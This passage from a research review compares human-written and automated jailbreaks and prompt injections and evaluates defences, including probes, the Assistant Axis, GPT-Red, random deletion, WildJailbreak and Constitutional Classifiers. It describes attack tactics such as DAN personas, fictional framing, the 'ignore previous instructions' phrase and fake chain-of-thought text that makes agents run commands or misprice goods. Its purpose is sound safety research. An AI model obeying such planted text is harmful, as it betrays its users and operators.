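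Next, the researchers tested the probes on a method left out of the training data, and repeated this for each of the ten most successful methods. Accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. Mistral's model, which had no explicit safety training, was the exception. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a model. They also used the probes to change activations, which made the models more or less likely to comply, so the features have some causal effect. The attacks could still share a feature that these probes could not detect.

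The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they made different comparisons. Ball and colleagues compared requests with and without a jailbreak, which shows what jailbreaks tend to change, while Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones, which shows what makes a jailbreak succeed. Different prompts could weaken refusal in different ways and still produce similar changes in the model by the end of the prompt. The probes' failure to generalise could equally reflect differences between two hand-written methods, so it isn't evidence of a divide between hand-written and generated prompts.

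The more recent *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured harmfulness and refusal separately in Llama 3.1 8B during three types of successful attack: the DAN persona, PAIR's reworded requests, and CodeAttack, which disguises requests as code. The patterns were similar in Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
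|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| PAIR | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Weak | Weak | Moderate |

The model represented the request as harmful with DAN but didn't refuse it, whereas with PAIR it represented the request as fairly harmless. That could be partly because PAIR's revisions sometimes drift towards a more innocent question. But the harmfulness signal returned during the replies, so at least some of the answers were probably still harmful.

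The PAIR result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that successful attacks suppress refusal while the model processes the prompt, because the refusal signal was strong and the model still answered. These results come from measuring the signals without changing them, so they can't show which signal caused the model to comply.

These results also don't show that people and programs attack different parts of the model. DAN and PAIR differ in technique as well as authorship, and a person could reword a request just as PAIR does. Chua and colleagues left out GCG because Arditi and colleagues had already studied it, but Zhao and colleagues tested suffixes, persuasion and templates. Overall, these jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal, while the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some of them. In Qwen2, a classifier based on the harmfulness signal still detected 75% of the persuasion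 prompts, so making a request sound reasonable doesn't always hide its harm.

### Personas and the Assistant Axis

The DAN result doesn't show what a persona changes besides weakening refusal. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and elsewhere, examined how models represent the characters they play. It used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are larger than the models used in most of this research.

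The researchers had each model play 275 roles, with five system messages for each role and 240 questions that different characters should answer differently. They then averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, the main difference among these averages ran from characters such as ghosts and bards at one end to consultants and reviewers at the other. The model's default character was almost at the consultants' end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activations for the default character minus the average for all the fully acted roles.

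The test of whether this axis affects jailbreaks used 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question. The questions drew harmful replies 0.5–4.5% of the time when asked alone and 65.3–88.5% of the time with a persona. Steering the models towards the assistant's end of the axis greatly reduced harmful replies. The models usually gave a harmless answer rather than refusing. When asked how to disrupt companies that damage the environment, for example, Llama suggested boycotts instead of sabotage. Steering away from the assistant's end made the jailbreaks slightly more successful.

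Constant steering can make a model's answers worse, so the researchers also tried a method that acts only when a model has moved too far from its default character. For activations h, an axis v of length 1 and a minimum strength τ, it computes

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

If τ is 5, this raises a strength of 2 along the axis to 5 and leaves a strength of 7 unchanged. The researchers set the minimum at about the default character's typical strength and applied it to 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama. Harmful replies to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is causal evidence that persona jailbreaks work partly by moving a model away from its default character.

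Distance from the default is only part of the explanation, since about 40% of the harmful replies remained. In another experiment, the researchers gave Qwen a role, asked an unrelated question, and then asked a harmful one. The further the first reply was from the assistant's end, the more likely the second was to be harmful, but the correlation was only moderate. The choice of character also matters, since demons gave more harmful answers than angels even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

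Models can also leave their default character without a jailbreak. In simulated conversations, they drifted from it when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature, and stayed close to it when users asked for help with code. How close a model stayed to that character depended mainly on the user's latest message, which may be why people who wrote persona jailbreaks often prepared a reminder to send when the model dropped the role.

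The personas in the jailbreak tests came from Shah and colleagues, who had used a language model to write them, so the results apply to generated prompts that use a tactic people invented. Lu and colleagues didn't test the axis against GCG suffixes, so it isn't known whether these gibberish strings also move a model away from its default character or get past refusal while leaving that character in place.

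## Who finds more working attacks, people or programs?

Programs are far better than people at attacking image classifiers. Algorithms that need little computation reliably broke proposed defences, and no human could compete by changing pixels by hand. In ordinary computer security, experts usually find the best attacks themselves and use software to help. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that researchers treated language models like image classifiers and relied on algorithms to attack them, although experts working by trial and error routinely did better. In the paper's own tests, published in October 2025, people did better than algorithms. Nine months later, OpenAI announced an attacker model that did far better than people in a different set of tests.

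### What makes a comparison unfair

Programs and people are rarely tested under the same conditions. A program may get thousands of queries and access to the target's gradients, while a person may get half an hour in a chat window. But a person can read a refusal and think of a reply to it, which GCG can't do. The requests they try and the judges that score their attacks often differ too.

Nguyen and colleagues showed how much the number of attempts alone can affect results, using two attacks on Vicuna. DeepInception, the science-fiction template, got one response per request. The other attack had the model reword each request until it stopped refusing, with five separate searches of up to five rewordings each. Rewording had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for DeepInception. When the researchers limited both attacks to five responses per request, which left rewording with a single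 search, DeepInception succeeded 66% of the time and rewording 16%. Some of the reversal may have come from rewording losing four of its five starting points. The limit also didn't equalise the work, because rewording needs extra model calls to write new versions and check for refusals.

A program can also have an advantage if the judge that guides its search helps to grade the results. In the same study, one Qwen model scored PAIR's attempts during the search and then helped to grade the final results. An attack that adapts to a judge's scores may end up exploiting the judge's mistakes, whereas someone typing into a chat window usually gets no scores to adapt to.

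Some comparisons have no live human attackers. Two widely used benchmarks from 2024, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, instead used human-written prompts that had been circulating online. HarmBench put each request into a fixed set of shared templates. On Qwen 7B, the resulting prompts succeeded about a third as often as GCG. JailbreakBench used a single persona, AIM, which worked well on Vicuna but not on Llama 2 or newer versions of GPT-3.5.

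These results mostly show how well old prompts still work. GCG computed a new suffix for each request on the model it was attacking, while the templates had been public long enough for developers to train against them. Developers seem to have done this with the best-known jailbreaks of GPT-3.5 in 2023. A person attacking the model live would have tried something else if a template failed.

### Experienced testers against six programs

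Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had human testers try to get answers to 240 of HarmBench's harmful requests. The testers worked for Scale AI, which tests models commercially, and most had already tried to break at least three leading language models before those models were released. They attacked four versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, each with a different added defence.

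Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request and could use only a chat window. If the first tester succeeded only partly, a second one started from scratch. A reviewer checked the successes, and if the reviewer rejected one, a third tester tried again. GPT-4o made the final check. The six programs were GCG, AutoPrompt, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, PAIR and Zero-Shot, a simple method in which a language model writes the prompts. Unlike the testers, GCG and AutoPrompt could use the models' weights.

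On the three defences where the researchers could run the programs themselves, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the six programs combined, even though the combined score counted a request as broken if any program succeeded. On the fourth, a closed system called Cygnet, people succeeded 70.4% of the time. Cygnet's developers had reported 0% for automated attacks, but under different test conditions. Cygnet had also resisted automated attacks better than a related open defence, yet people broke it more often. A defence's score against programs is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist people.

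The experiment has a large confound. The testers could hold a conversation, and 91.6% of their successful jailbreaks took more than one message, while the programs had to succeed with a single message. We therefore can't tell whether people won because they were people or because they had several turns. Crescendo, a program that attacks over several turns, already existed, but Li and colleagues left it out because its code wasn't available. They suggest limiting people to one message in a future test. The programs also ran on HarmBench's default settings, so tuning them for these defences might have narrowed the gap.

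Li and colleagues ran another test on a model that had undergone "unlearning", a kind of training meant to remove dangerous biological knowledge. People beat the best single program at recovering this knowledge by 39.6 percentage points, and all six programs combined by 25.6. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and found 30 minutes too short, so the researchers removed the time limit. The testers spent 240 hours in total on 43 questions, or more than five hours per question.

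### Scripts against typing

Logs from a public website suggest the opposite. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Pearce and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a site where people practise attacking AI systems. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs the site. In most of the 30 challenges, users had to get a language model to reveal a secret or misuse a tool, so the challenges were closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking.

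Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who typed everything. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so a difference in the mix of challenges doesn't explain the gap. On many of these, though, only a few users had automated anything.

The number of attempts probably explains a lot of the gap. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. If every attempt had a 1% chance of working, eight attempts would succeed about 8% of the time and 472 attempts about 99% of the time, so automated sessions could succeed far more often even if their prompts were no better.

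The users also chose their own methods, and those who write scripts are likely to be more skilled and determined. The logs don't record who used a script, so the researchers inferred this from the number and timing of requests and from what users typed. Their initial rules labelled any session with ten or fewer requests as manual, so somebody who tried three prompts and gave up would usually count as a manual failure. Giving scripts to typical users might therefore raise their success rate by much less than 22 percentage points.

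The "automated" group also includes a lot of human work. In 187 of its 347 cases, the user had both typed prompts and run scripts on the same challenge. These users succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who only used scripts. Many of them may have turned to scripts only after failing by hand, so the gap doesn't show that typing prompts lowered their success rate.

When people did succeed by typing, they were about five times as fast as scripts in the median case, partly because people don't write scripts for challenges that take two minutes. But the two examples Mulla and colleagues describe also show a difference in style. One script read a hidden database table on its 614th attempt, with a query containing a slightly misspelt table name. A person working on another challenge got a secret string on the twelfth attempt by pretending to want help with a riddle.

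### A crowd against a search program

Nasr and colleagues set out to show that defences look strong mainly because their developers test them badly, using old lists of attacks or generic algorithms with small budgets. They used four kinds of attacker against 12 published defences. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of them.

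| Attacker | How it worked | Defences attacked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | GCG, using the model's weights | 1 | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model trained on the scores of its own attacks | 4 | 98% and 100% on the two jailbreak defences |
| Search | A language model that rewrote earlier attacks | 8 | 71–99% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 47–81% with GPT-5 Mini |
| People | A contest with more than 500 participants | 8 | At least one success in every challenge |

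The reinforcement-learning attacker started as a model with no safety training. For each defence, it received the methods section of the paper that introduced that defence. It wrote an attack, received the reply and a score, and tried again, up to five times per session. It had 32 sessions for each request, and training made it more likely to write the kinds of attack that scored well.

The search program kept a pool of attacks and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write new versions of them. Another model scored each version from 1 to 10, because a record of only success or failure would not have shown whether the attacks were improving. The search stopped after at most 800 queries.

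People competed through a website for $20,000 in prizes. They hid text in data that an AI agent would read, such as a message or a calendar entry, to try to make the agent do something its user hadn't asked for. They could see the agent's reasoning and actions, but not which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. The search program, by contrast, received a filter's confidence scores whenever it attacked a model protected by one.

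Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search program on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search program succeeded in 69%. The human group also needed fewer queries overall.

This compares hundreds of people with a single run of one algorithm. If 200 people each had only a 2% chance of breaking a particular scenario and tried independently, there would be about a 98% chance that at least one succeeded. More attempts would help the search program too. At least one of three independent runs would succeed 97% of the time if every scenario were equally hard, though some were probably harder than others. Nasr and colleagues expect repeated runs to help a lot, since results varied widely from run to run. Letting one run go on longer would probably help less, because most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

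A comparison with individuals is fairer, and much closer. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search program, and the program beat the other two people. The comparison is still imperfect because people put more effort into some scenarios than others. The results suggest that the program was about as good as a committed individual, and that the crowd did better because it contained many different people.

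The share of successful attempts would be an even worse measure of human ability. When participants attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash in one scenario, 9.3% of their submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with the PromptGuard filter. The filter can only block suspicious text, so it shouldn't make attacks easier. Different people probably attacked the filtered version, or the same people did after learning what worked.

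People and the reinforcement-learning attacker never attacked the same defence, so the study can't compare them. Against a jailbreak defence that adds protective text to the prompt, the attacker generated a prompt requesting forbidden technical information as a document belonging to a scientist in a spy thriller, and stressing that everything was fiction. People had been using fiction in this way since 2022, so the attacker may have been copying them. The search program tried encodings, foreign languages, unusual formats and fake system logs, and the researchers noticed no strategy that was completely new.

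The programs also found ways to score well without succeeding. In one test, the goal was to make a model output a particular phrase. The reinforcement-learning attacker learned to repeat the phrase many times, which raised its score but was a poor test of the defence. The researchers therefore checked the attacks scored as successful by hand.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* also criticizes automated attackers, saying that they often repeat known strategies or else produce new attacks that don't work. In July 2026 the company presented an attacker model trained on a much larger scale, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained the attacker with about as much computation as it uses on reinforcement learning for one of its recent GPT-5 models.

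GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which attacker and defender models trained against each other. In each round, the software picks an ordinary task for a defender, such as searching the web or fixing code. It also picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as a search result or an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send a secret key to an outside address. GPT-Red writes an attack to a file, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. It may repeat this many times before submitting a final version.

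The software rejects attacks that break the rules, for example by changing text that an outsider couldn't reach, and gives GPT-Red no reward for them. If an attack follows the rules, the software plants it and runs the defender. GPT-Red receives a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender receives one if it ignores the attack and finishes its task. Training then updates both models' weights, so GPT-Red has to keep finding new attacks as the defenders learn to resist the old ones.

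At the start of training, GPT-Red used the stock phrase of hand-written prompt injection, telling the target model to ignore its previous instructions. The best known of its later, more complicated attacks is the "fake chain of thought", which imitates the working text that many models write before they answer. GPT-Red planted text in a search result that cited an invented policy, reasoned about what the policy required and concluded that the target model should run a certain command. The model treated the text as its own reasoning and ran the command. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that such attacks on GPT-5.1 had success rates as high as 95% or more.

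Ye and colleagues, who had been studying how a text's style can mislead models about its source, discovered the same attack independently at about the same time. GPT-Red's most striking invention therefore shows that a program can get well beyond the stock phrases it starts with, but not that programs can find things that people can't. Wallace and colleagues initialised GPT-Red from a model with extensive knowledge of prompt injection, but it can't have learned this attack from a published description if none existed.

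Trained attackers often settle on one style, as early versions of GPT-Red did when they faced a single defender. Training against many different defenders reduced the problem. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, so the attacker had apparently learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

### How GPT-Red compared with people

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest that produced the human results. For three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by planting text in the data that AI agents read. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. Participants could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly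 which action they had to cause.

OpenAI recreated these scenarios with GPT-5.1 as the target and had its own models write new attacks. GPT-Red had not trained on the scenarios, but according to the announcement it succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for people.

Tests of other attackers help explain the gap. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without trying it first. It did much better when it could test its attacks on the target and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still. This suggests that GPT-Red's training helped, but so did the chance to experiment. In another comparison, both models tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy ones, but only GPT-Red kept making progress after that.

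It is less clear what the 13% for people measures. The announcement presents it as a share of scenarios, while the paper calls the same comparison an average attack success rate, and the two can be very different. Across all the models in the original contest, people succeeded in 3.2% of their attempts and in 12.8% of the attacks they submitted for judging.

But the crowd as a whole did much better than that. The organisers later built a dataset of 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each pairing of a model and a scenario, so people must have broken at least 298 of the 533 possible pairings, or 56%. GPT-5.1 may have been harder to break than most of the other models, but 13% still looks more like the success rate of a typical human attack than the share of scenarios that anybody broke. The human figure would probably have been higher if OpenAI had counted one person's success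 as a success for the whole crowd, as Nasr and colleagues did.

The conditions weren't equal either. GPT-Red had trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models, while the contest hid the models' names. Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, so some got much less attention than others. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled people disproportionately influenced the results, so the average is a poor guide to what the best of them could do. GPT-Red's advantage over the average human attack is too large for these differences to explain easily, but it is still unclear whether GPT-Red would beat the best individuals or a crowd.

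GPT-Red also worked on a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices and taking orders from staff over a chat service. GPT-Red was given a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It used false information suggesting that its message came from a trusted administrator.

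Wallace and colleagues caution in a footnote that their result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that it misses. The design of the test makes this quite likely. People had already decided what the agent would be doing, where an attacker could plant text and what harm to aim for, and GPT-Red only had to supply the text. A test like this can't measure the ability to notice that an overlooked part of a system is open to attack. OpenAI says it will keep using human testers alongside the model.

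### What this leaves unknown about jailbreaks

In both studies, the people attempted only prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues also tested two jailbreak defences, but only with programs. There are several reasons to doubt that the results apply to jailbreaks.

One difference is that prompt injection is easier to score than jailbreaking. Software can check whether an agent sent an email or changed a price, so a program can detect success automatically. With a jailbreak, somebody has to decide whether an answer is harmful and useful, and judges often disagree. A program that relies on an unreliable judge may produce attacks that only look successful. A person can at least read the answer, though that helps less on technical subjects, as Li and colleagues' testers found with biology.

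The studies also differ in whether attackers could hold a conversation. The contest behind the GPT-Red comparison gave attackers one chance to plant text and no chance to respond to the agent. Most of the successful jailbreaks in Li and colleagues' study took several messages. If people's main strength is steering a conversation, a contest about planted text won't measure it.

GPT-Red was trained on jailbreaks, including some over several turns. Its reward depended on how close the target model's reply came to the most harmful possible answer. The software rejected attacks that didn't resemble a plausible conversation, and attacks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked for a translation. In Wallace and colleagues' example, the attacker asks for dangerous chemistry as background for a steampunk novel. Nasr and colleagues' attacker produced the same kind of fictional frame.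 But GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations than on other attacks, and the comparison with people didn't cover either.

Li and colleagues' results therefore remain the most direct comparison of people and programs on jailbreaks among these studies, and people did better. The results date from 2024, and later programs such as the RedDarwin coding agent are much stronger, but RedDarwin's researchers didn't ask anyone to attack the same requests by hand. To compare the two fairly, they would have to give individual testers and separate runs of the program the same requests, the same number of messages and the same chance to reply to a refusal. They would also have to have people grade the answers without knowing which side had obtained them.

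## Does a defence built against one kind of prompt stop the other?

The closed system Cygnet reportedly withstood automated attacks but not human testers. A perplexity filter can catch gibberish but not a fluent role-play prompt. To find out whether protection carries over, researchers need to build a defence against one kind of prompt and then test it on the other. Few studies were designed to do this, but several come close.

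### Deleting part of the prompt

Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*, started from the idea that adversarial prompts are fragile. Their defence first checks whether the model refuses the original prompt. If the model doesn't refuse, a program makes 20 copies of the prompt, deletes a random 30% of the tokens from each, and has the model begin a reply to each copy. It rejects the prompt if more than 20% of these replies (at least five) open with a typical refusal. The model needs no further training.

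The researchers tested this on GCG attacks and on the five most popular prompts on Jailbreak Chat in September 2023, each combined with 30 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Prompts | Model | No defence | With random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, a suffix for each request | Vicuna | 98.7 | 10.7 |
| GCG, a suffix for each request | Guanaco | 96.0 | 6.7 |
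| GCG, general suffixes | Vicuna | 83.3 | 11.3 |
| GCG, general suffixes | Guanaco | 78.7 | 8.7 |
| Hand-written | Vicuna | 98.7 | 12.0 |
| Hand-written | Guanaco | 94.7 | 9.3 |
| Hand-written | GPT-3.5 | 82.0 | 8.0 |

(The paper's text gives 98.4% for hand-written prompts on undefended Vicuna, but no whole number out of 150 prompts matches that figure.)

The protection carried over almost completely, and the defended models still answered at least 92% of harmless requests. The carry-over is surprising because a persona prompt with 30% of its tokens missing is often still readable. The deletions may remove rules that the prompt depends on, or the model may apologise simply because the text is damaged. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The reported rates for harmless requests are the same in both tests, so the researchers evidently didn't put harmless questions inside the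 hand-written prompts to see whether the defence rejected those too.

Cao and colleagues also prove a guarantee, but it holds only when the probability of deleting every adversarial token exceeds the 20% rejection threshold. At the default settings, the defence deletes a single added token 30% of the time, but it deletes both of two added tokens at most 9% of the time. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to a 20-token suffix or a page-long persona, so the case for the defence depends on the experiments.

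Those experiments mostly used attacks made for the undefended models. When the researchers ran AutoDAN and TAP directly against the defended model, neither succeeded. They suspect the attacks failed because the defence always gives the same refusal, which provides no sign of progress to guide a search. This may hinder a person less, since a person can try a different idea. The result also calls for caution because Nasr and colleagues later adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them.

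SmoothLLM, another defence from 2023, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and goes by the majority of the replies. This should disrupt a suffix that depends on exact tokens, but it is less likely to stop a hand-written prompt, because models can usually understand text with a few typos. Typos can even help a hand-written prompt get past a defence that relies on exact wording. Shen and colleagues found this with GPT-3.5, which had apparently learned to recognise well-known jailbreaks by their wording.

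### Training on recombined human tactics

Developers can train a model on examples of attacks instead of filtering prompts. Jiang and colleagues' *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used tactics from real conversations to build WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 prompts with suitable replies. It contains plain harmful requests and harmful requests that a language model disguised using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. It also contains harmless prompts that resemble each of these, such as an innocent question inside an elaborate fictional frame.

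The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 200,000 of these examples and 300,000 ordinary instructions. They then repeated the training without some kinds of example. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The DAN prompts came from Shen and colleagues' collection.

| Safety examples used | New prompts built from the same tactics | DAN prompts | Harmless look-alikes refused (%) |
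|---|---|---|---|
| Those in an existing general dataset | 60.4 | 49.7 | 1.6 |
| All four kinds | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |
| Plain requests only, harmful and harmless | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Disguised requests only, harmful and harmless | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| Harmful requests only, plain and disguised | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 |

Training the model to refuse plain requests did little to protect it from disguised ones. Training it on disguised requests worked much better, though the unfamiliar DAN prompts still got through more often than new prompts built from familiar tactics.

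The model in the last row, trained only on harmful examples, blocked nearly every attack that resembled its training data, but it also refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like attacks. It was much worse at resisting DAN prompts than the model trained on harmless examples too. This suggests that it had learned to refuse prompts based on how they looked, while the other model had learned from the harmless examples to base refusals on what the user was asking for. Differences in the amount of training data could also explain some of the other model's advantage.

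Training on the same collection of jailbreaks doesn't necessarily work better. The researchers also tried a mixture of existing public safety data that included DAN prompts, and 27.3% of the DAN attacks still succeeded. They think the rest of that data was poorly suited to this kind of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Their main safety tests left out GCG's gibberish suffixes, so the results show that training on some human tactics helps against others, but not that it helps against gibberish.

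### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic uses separate models to monitor conversations with some of its chatbots. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trains these monitors from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, for example, the list permits explanations of household chemicals and forbids help with purifying restricted ones.

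A language model without safety training uses the list to write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Software then translates these examples, paraphrases them, or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes. Separately, the language model uses descriptions of known jailbreak techniques to write new attacks, some of which run over several messages. A program therefore writes the training attacks, but many of the techniques come from people.

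One classifier reads the prompt and another reads the reply. After each token, the reply classifier estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, and it can stop the reply midway. This check on the reply is a good reason to expect a defence built against one kind of prompt to work against the other. A persona and a GCG suffix look nothing alike, but if both work, they lead to similar forbidden answers, which the reply classifier can block without recognising the prompt.

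To test a prototype defence, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. They tried role-play, DAN, encodings and prompts written with help from other language models. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model gave.

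By a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unrestricted model would give, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues use this to illustrate why universal jailbreaks matter. If someone needed help with ten independent steps and had a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

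However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it too strict to use. The researchers trained a more practical version and tested it on automatically assembled attacks, including 5,681 that used techniques left out of its training. The attacks' success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them, while refusals of ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points. In related experiments, adding more kinds of rewriting to the training data generally improved the classifiers. But the researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds using their collection of jailbreaks, which may have slightly inflated the results.

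People then found attacks that the automated test had missed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on a public trial in which 339 people attacked a guarded model for a week. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants or teams then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single approach that worked on every question. Successful strategies included role-play and disguised wording, both of which people had used since 2022. The trial was easier in some ways because participants got automatic feedback on their answers and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, blocking more than 95% of a fixed set of attacks didn't guarantee that people would fail to find a universal jailbreak.

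### Judging the question and answer together

The older classifiers had a structural weakness, because each saw only one side of the conversation. An answer could look harmless unless the classifier also knew what the user had asked. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a classifier that reads the reply in the context of the prompt. The final version adds a cheap first stage, a probe that reads the chatbot's own activations. The probe checks every conversation and passes the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. For those conversations, the system combines the two scores:

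final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

People attacked four versions of the system. The table shows how many attacks got it to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model.

| Version | Attempts | Serious attacks found | Ordinary requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073 |
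| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050 |

The last version had the lowest rate of serious attacks, and nobody found a universal jailbreak for it in about 1,700 hours. But one serious attack in 198,000 attempts is too few to establish the ranking. At the first version's rate, the same number of attempts would produce 3.7 serious attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The models, questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests.

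Another result is closer to a cross-test. The researchers trained a probe largely on synthetic conversations, then tested it on about 7,000 attacks by people whose attempts had not been used in training. Only about 1.4% succeeded. The figure may be slightly too low, because they counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged any point in the reply. The probe and the external classifiers also tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. That makes sense if the probe uses some of the internal signals of harm that persist during many successful jailbreaks.

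The attacks that beat the older classifiers also made the model perform worse. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* warns that the gap between the two scores matters, because an attacker may be able to find a method that reduces accuracy less.

Attacks that combine human effort with automated tools remain a problem. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version in the table, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took a lot of work as well as automated tools. The tests also covered only a few kinds of weapons. A classifier can learn to recognise that material in almost any setting, but doing the same for every subject a chatbot should refuse would be harder.

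### Five defences against 13 attacks

The broadest recent comparison of defences comes from Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, short for "systematisation of knowledge". They tested five defences against 13 attacks on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. If an attack succeeds at rate α without a defence and α_d with it, the defence's score is

(α − α_d) / α,

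so a score of 100% means that it stopped every attack that had worked before.

The defences work at different points. SelfReminder adds safety instructions to the system message, Llama Guard checks prompts with a trained classifier, and Hidden State Guard examines the model's activations. Aligner rewrites the finished reply, while CircuitBreaker changes the model through further training. The table gives their scores on Mistral for six of the attacks.

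| Attack | SelfReminder | Llama Guard | Hidden State Guard | Aligner | CircuitBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written template with a searched suffix | 16 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 90 |
| GPTFuzzer's mutated human templates | 70 | 98 | 99 | 85 | 97 |
| PAIR | 15 | 25 | 96 | 12 | 47 |
| Persuasion | 1 | 33 | 100 | 2 | 68 |
| Translation into other languages | 78 | 87 | 20 | 34 | 86 |
| ActorBreaker, a multi-turn attack | 15 | 21 | 32 | 65 | 63 |

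Whether people or programs wrote a prompt does little to explain these results. Llama Guard stopped nearly all the attacks built on human templates, with or without a searched suffix, but it missed most of the fluent prompts that language models wrote for PAIR and the persuasion attack. On Llama 3 it had no effect on PAIR. Templates are easy to recognise because they contain blatant text about ignoring rules, which a reasonable-sounding request for the same information lacks.

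Hidden State Guard was the strongest defence overall. For 11 of the 13 attacks, it stopped at least 96% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded on both models, but it did badly against translated requests and conversations. SelfReminder's effectiveness depended heavily on the model. It stopped 94% of the persuasion attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on Llama 3 but 1% of those on Mistral, probably because Mistral has weaker safety training for the reminder to reinforce.

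These scores don't measure whether the defences made the models less useful. Xu and colleagues tested this with questions on subjects such as logic and mathematics, and most of the defences did little harm. But a filter that passes this test can still reject a harmless story because it resembles a jailbreak. WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks can detect this mistake. The researchers also want defences that monitor activations to be tested against attacks designed to evade them.

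### The same attack with a different system message

A model's resistance to an attack can change even when the attack stays the same. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) created prompts for seven open-weight models using PAIR, AutoDAN, and the template with a searched suffix from Andriushchenko and colleagues. They then resent the same prompts to each model with a system message that gave it a personality, such as conscientious or agreeable. These messages had nothing to do with safety, and plain harmful requests failed every time, whichever message was used.

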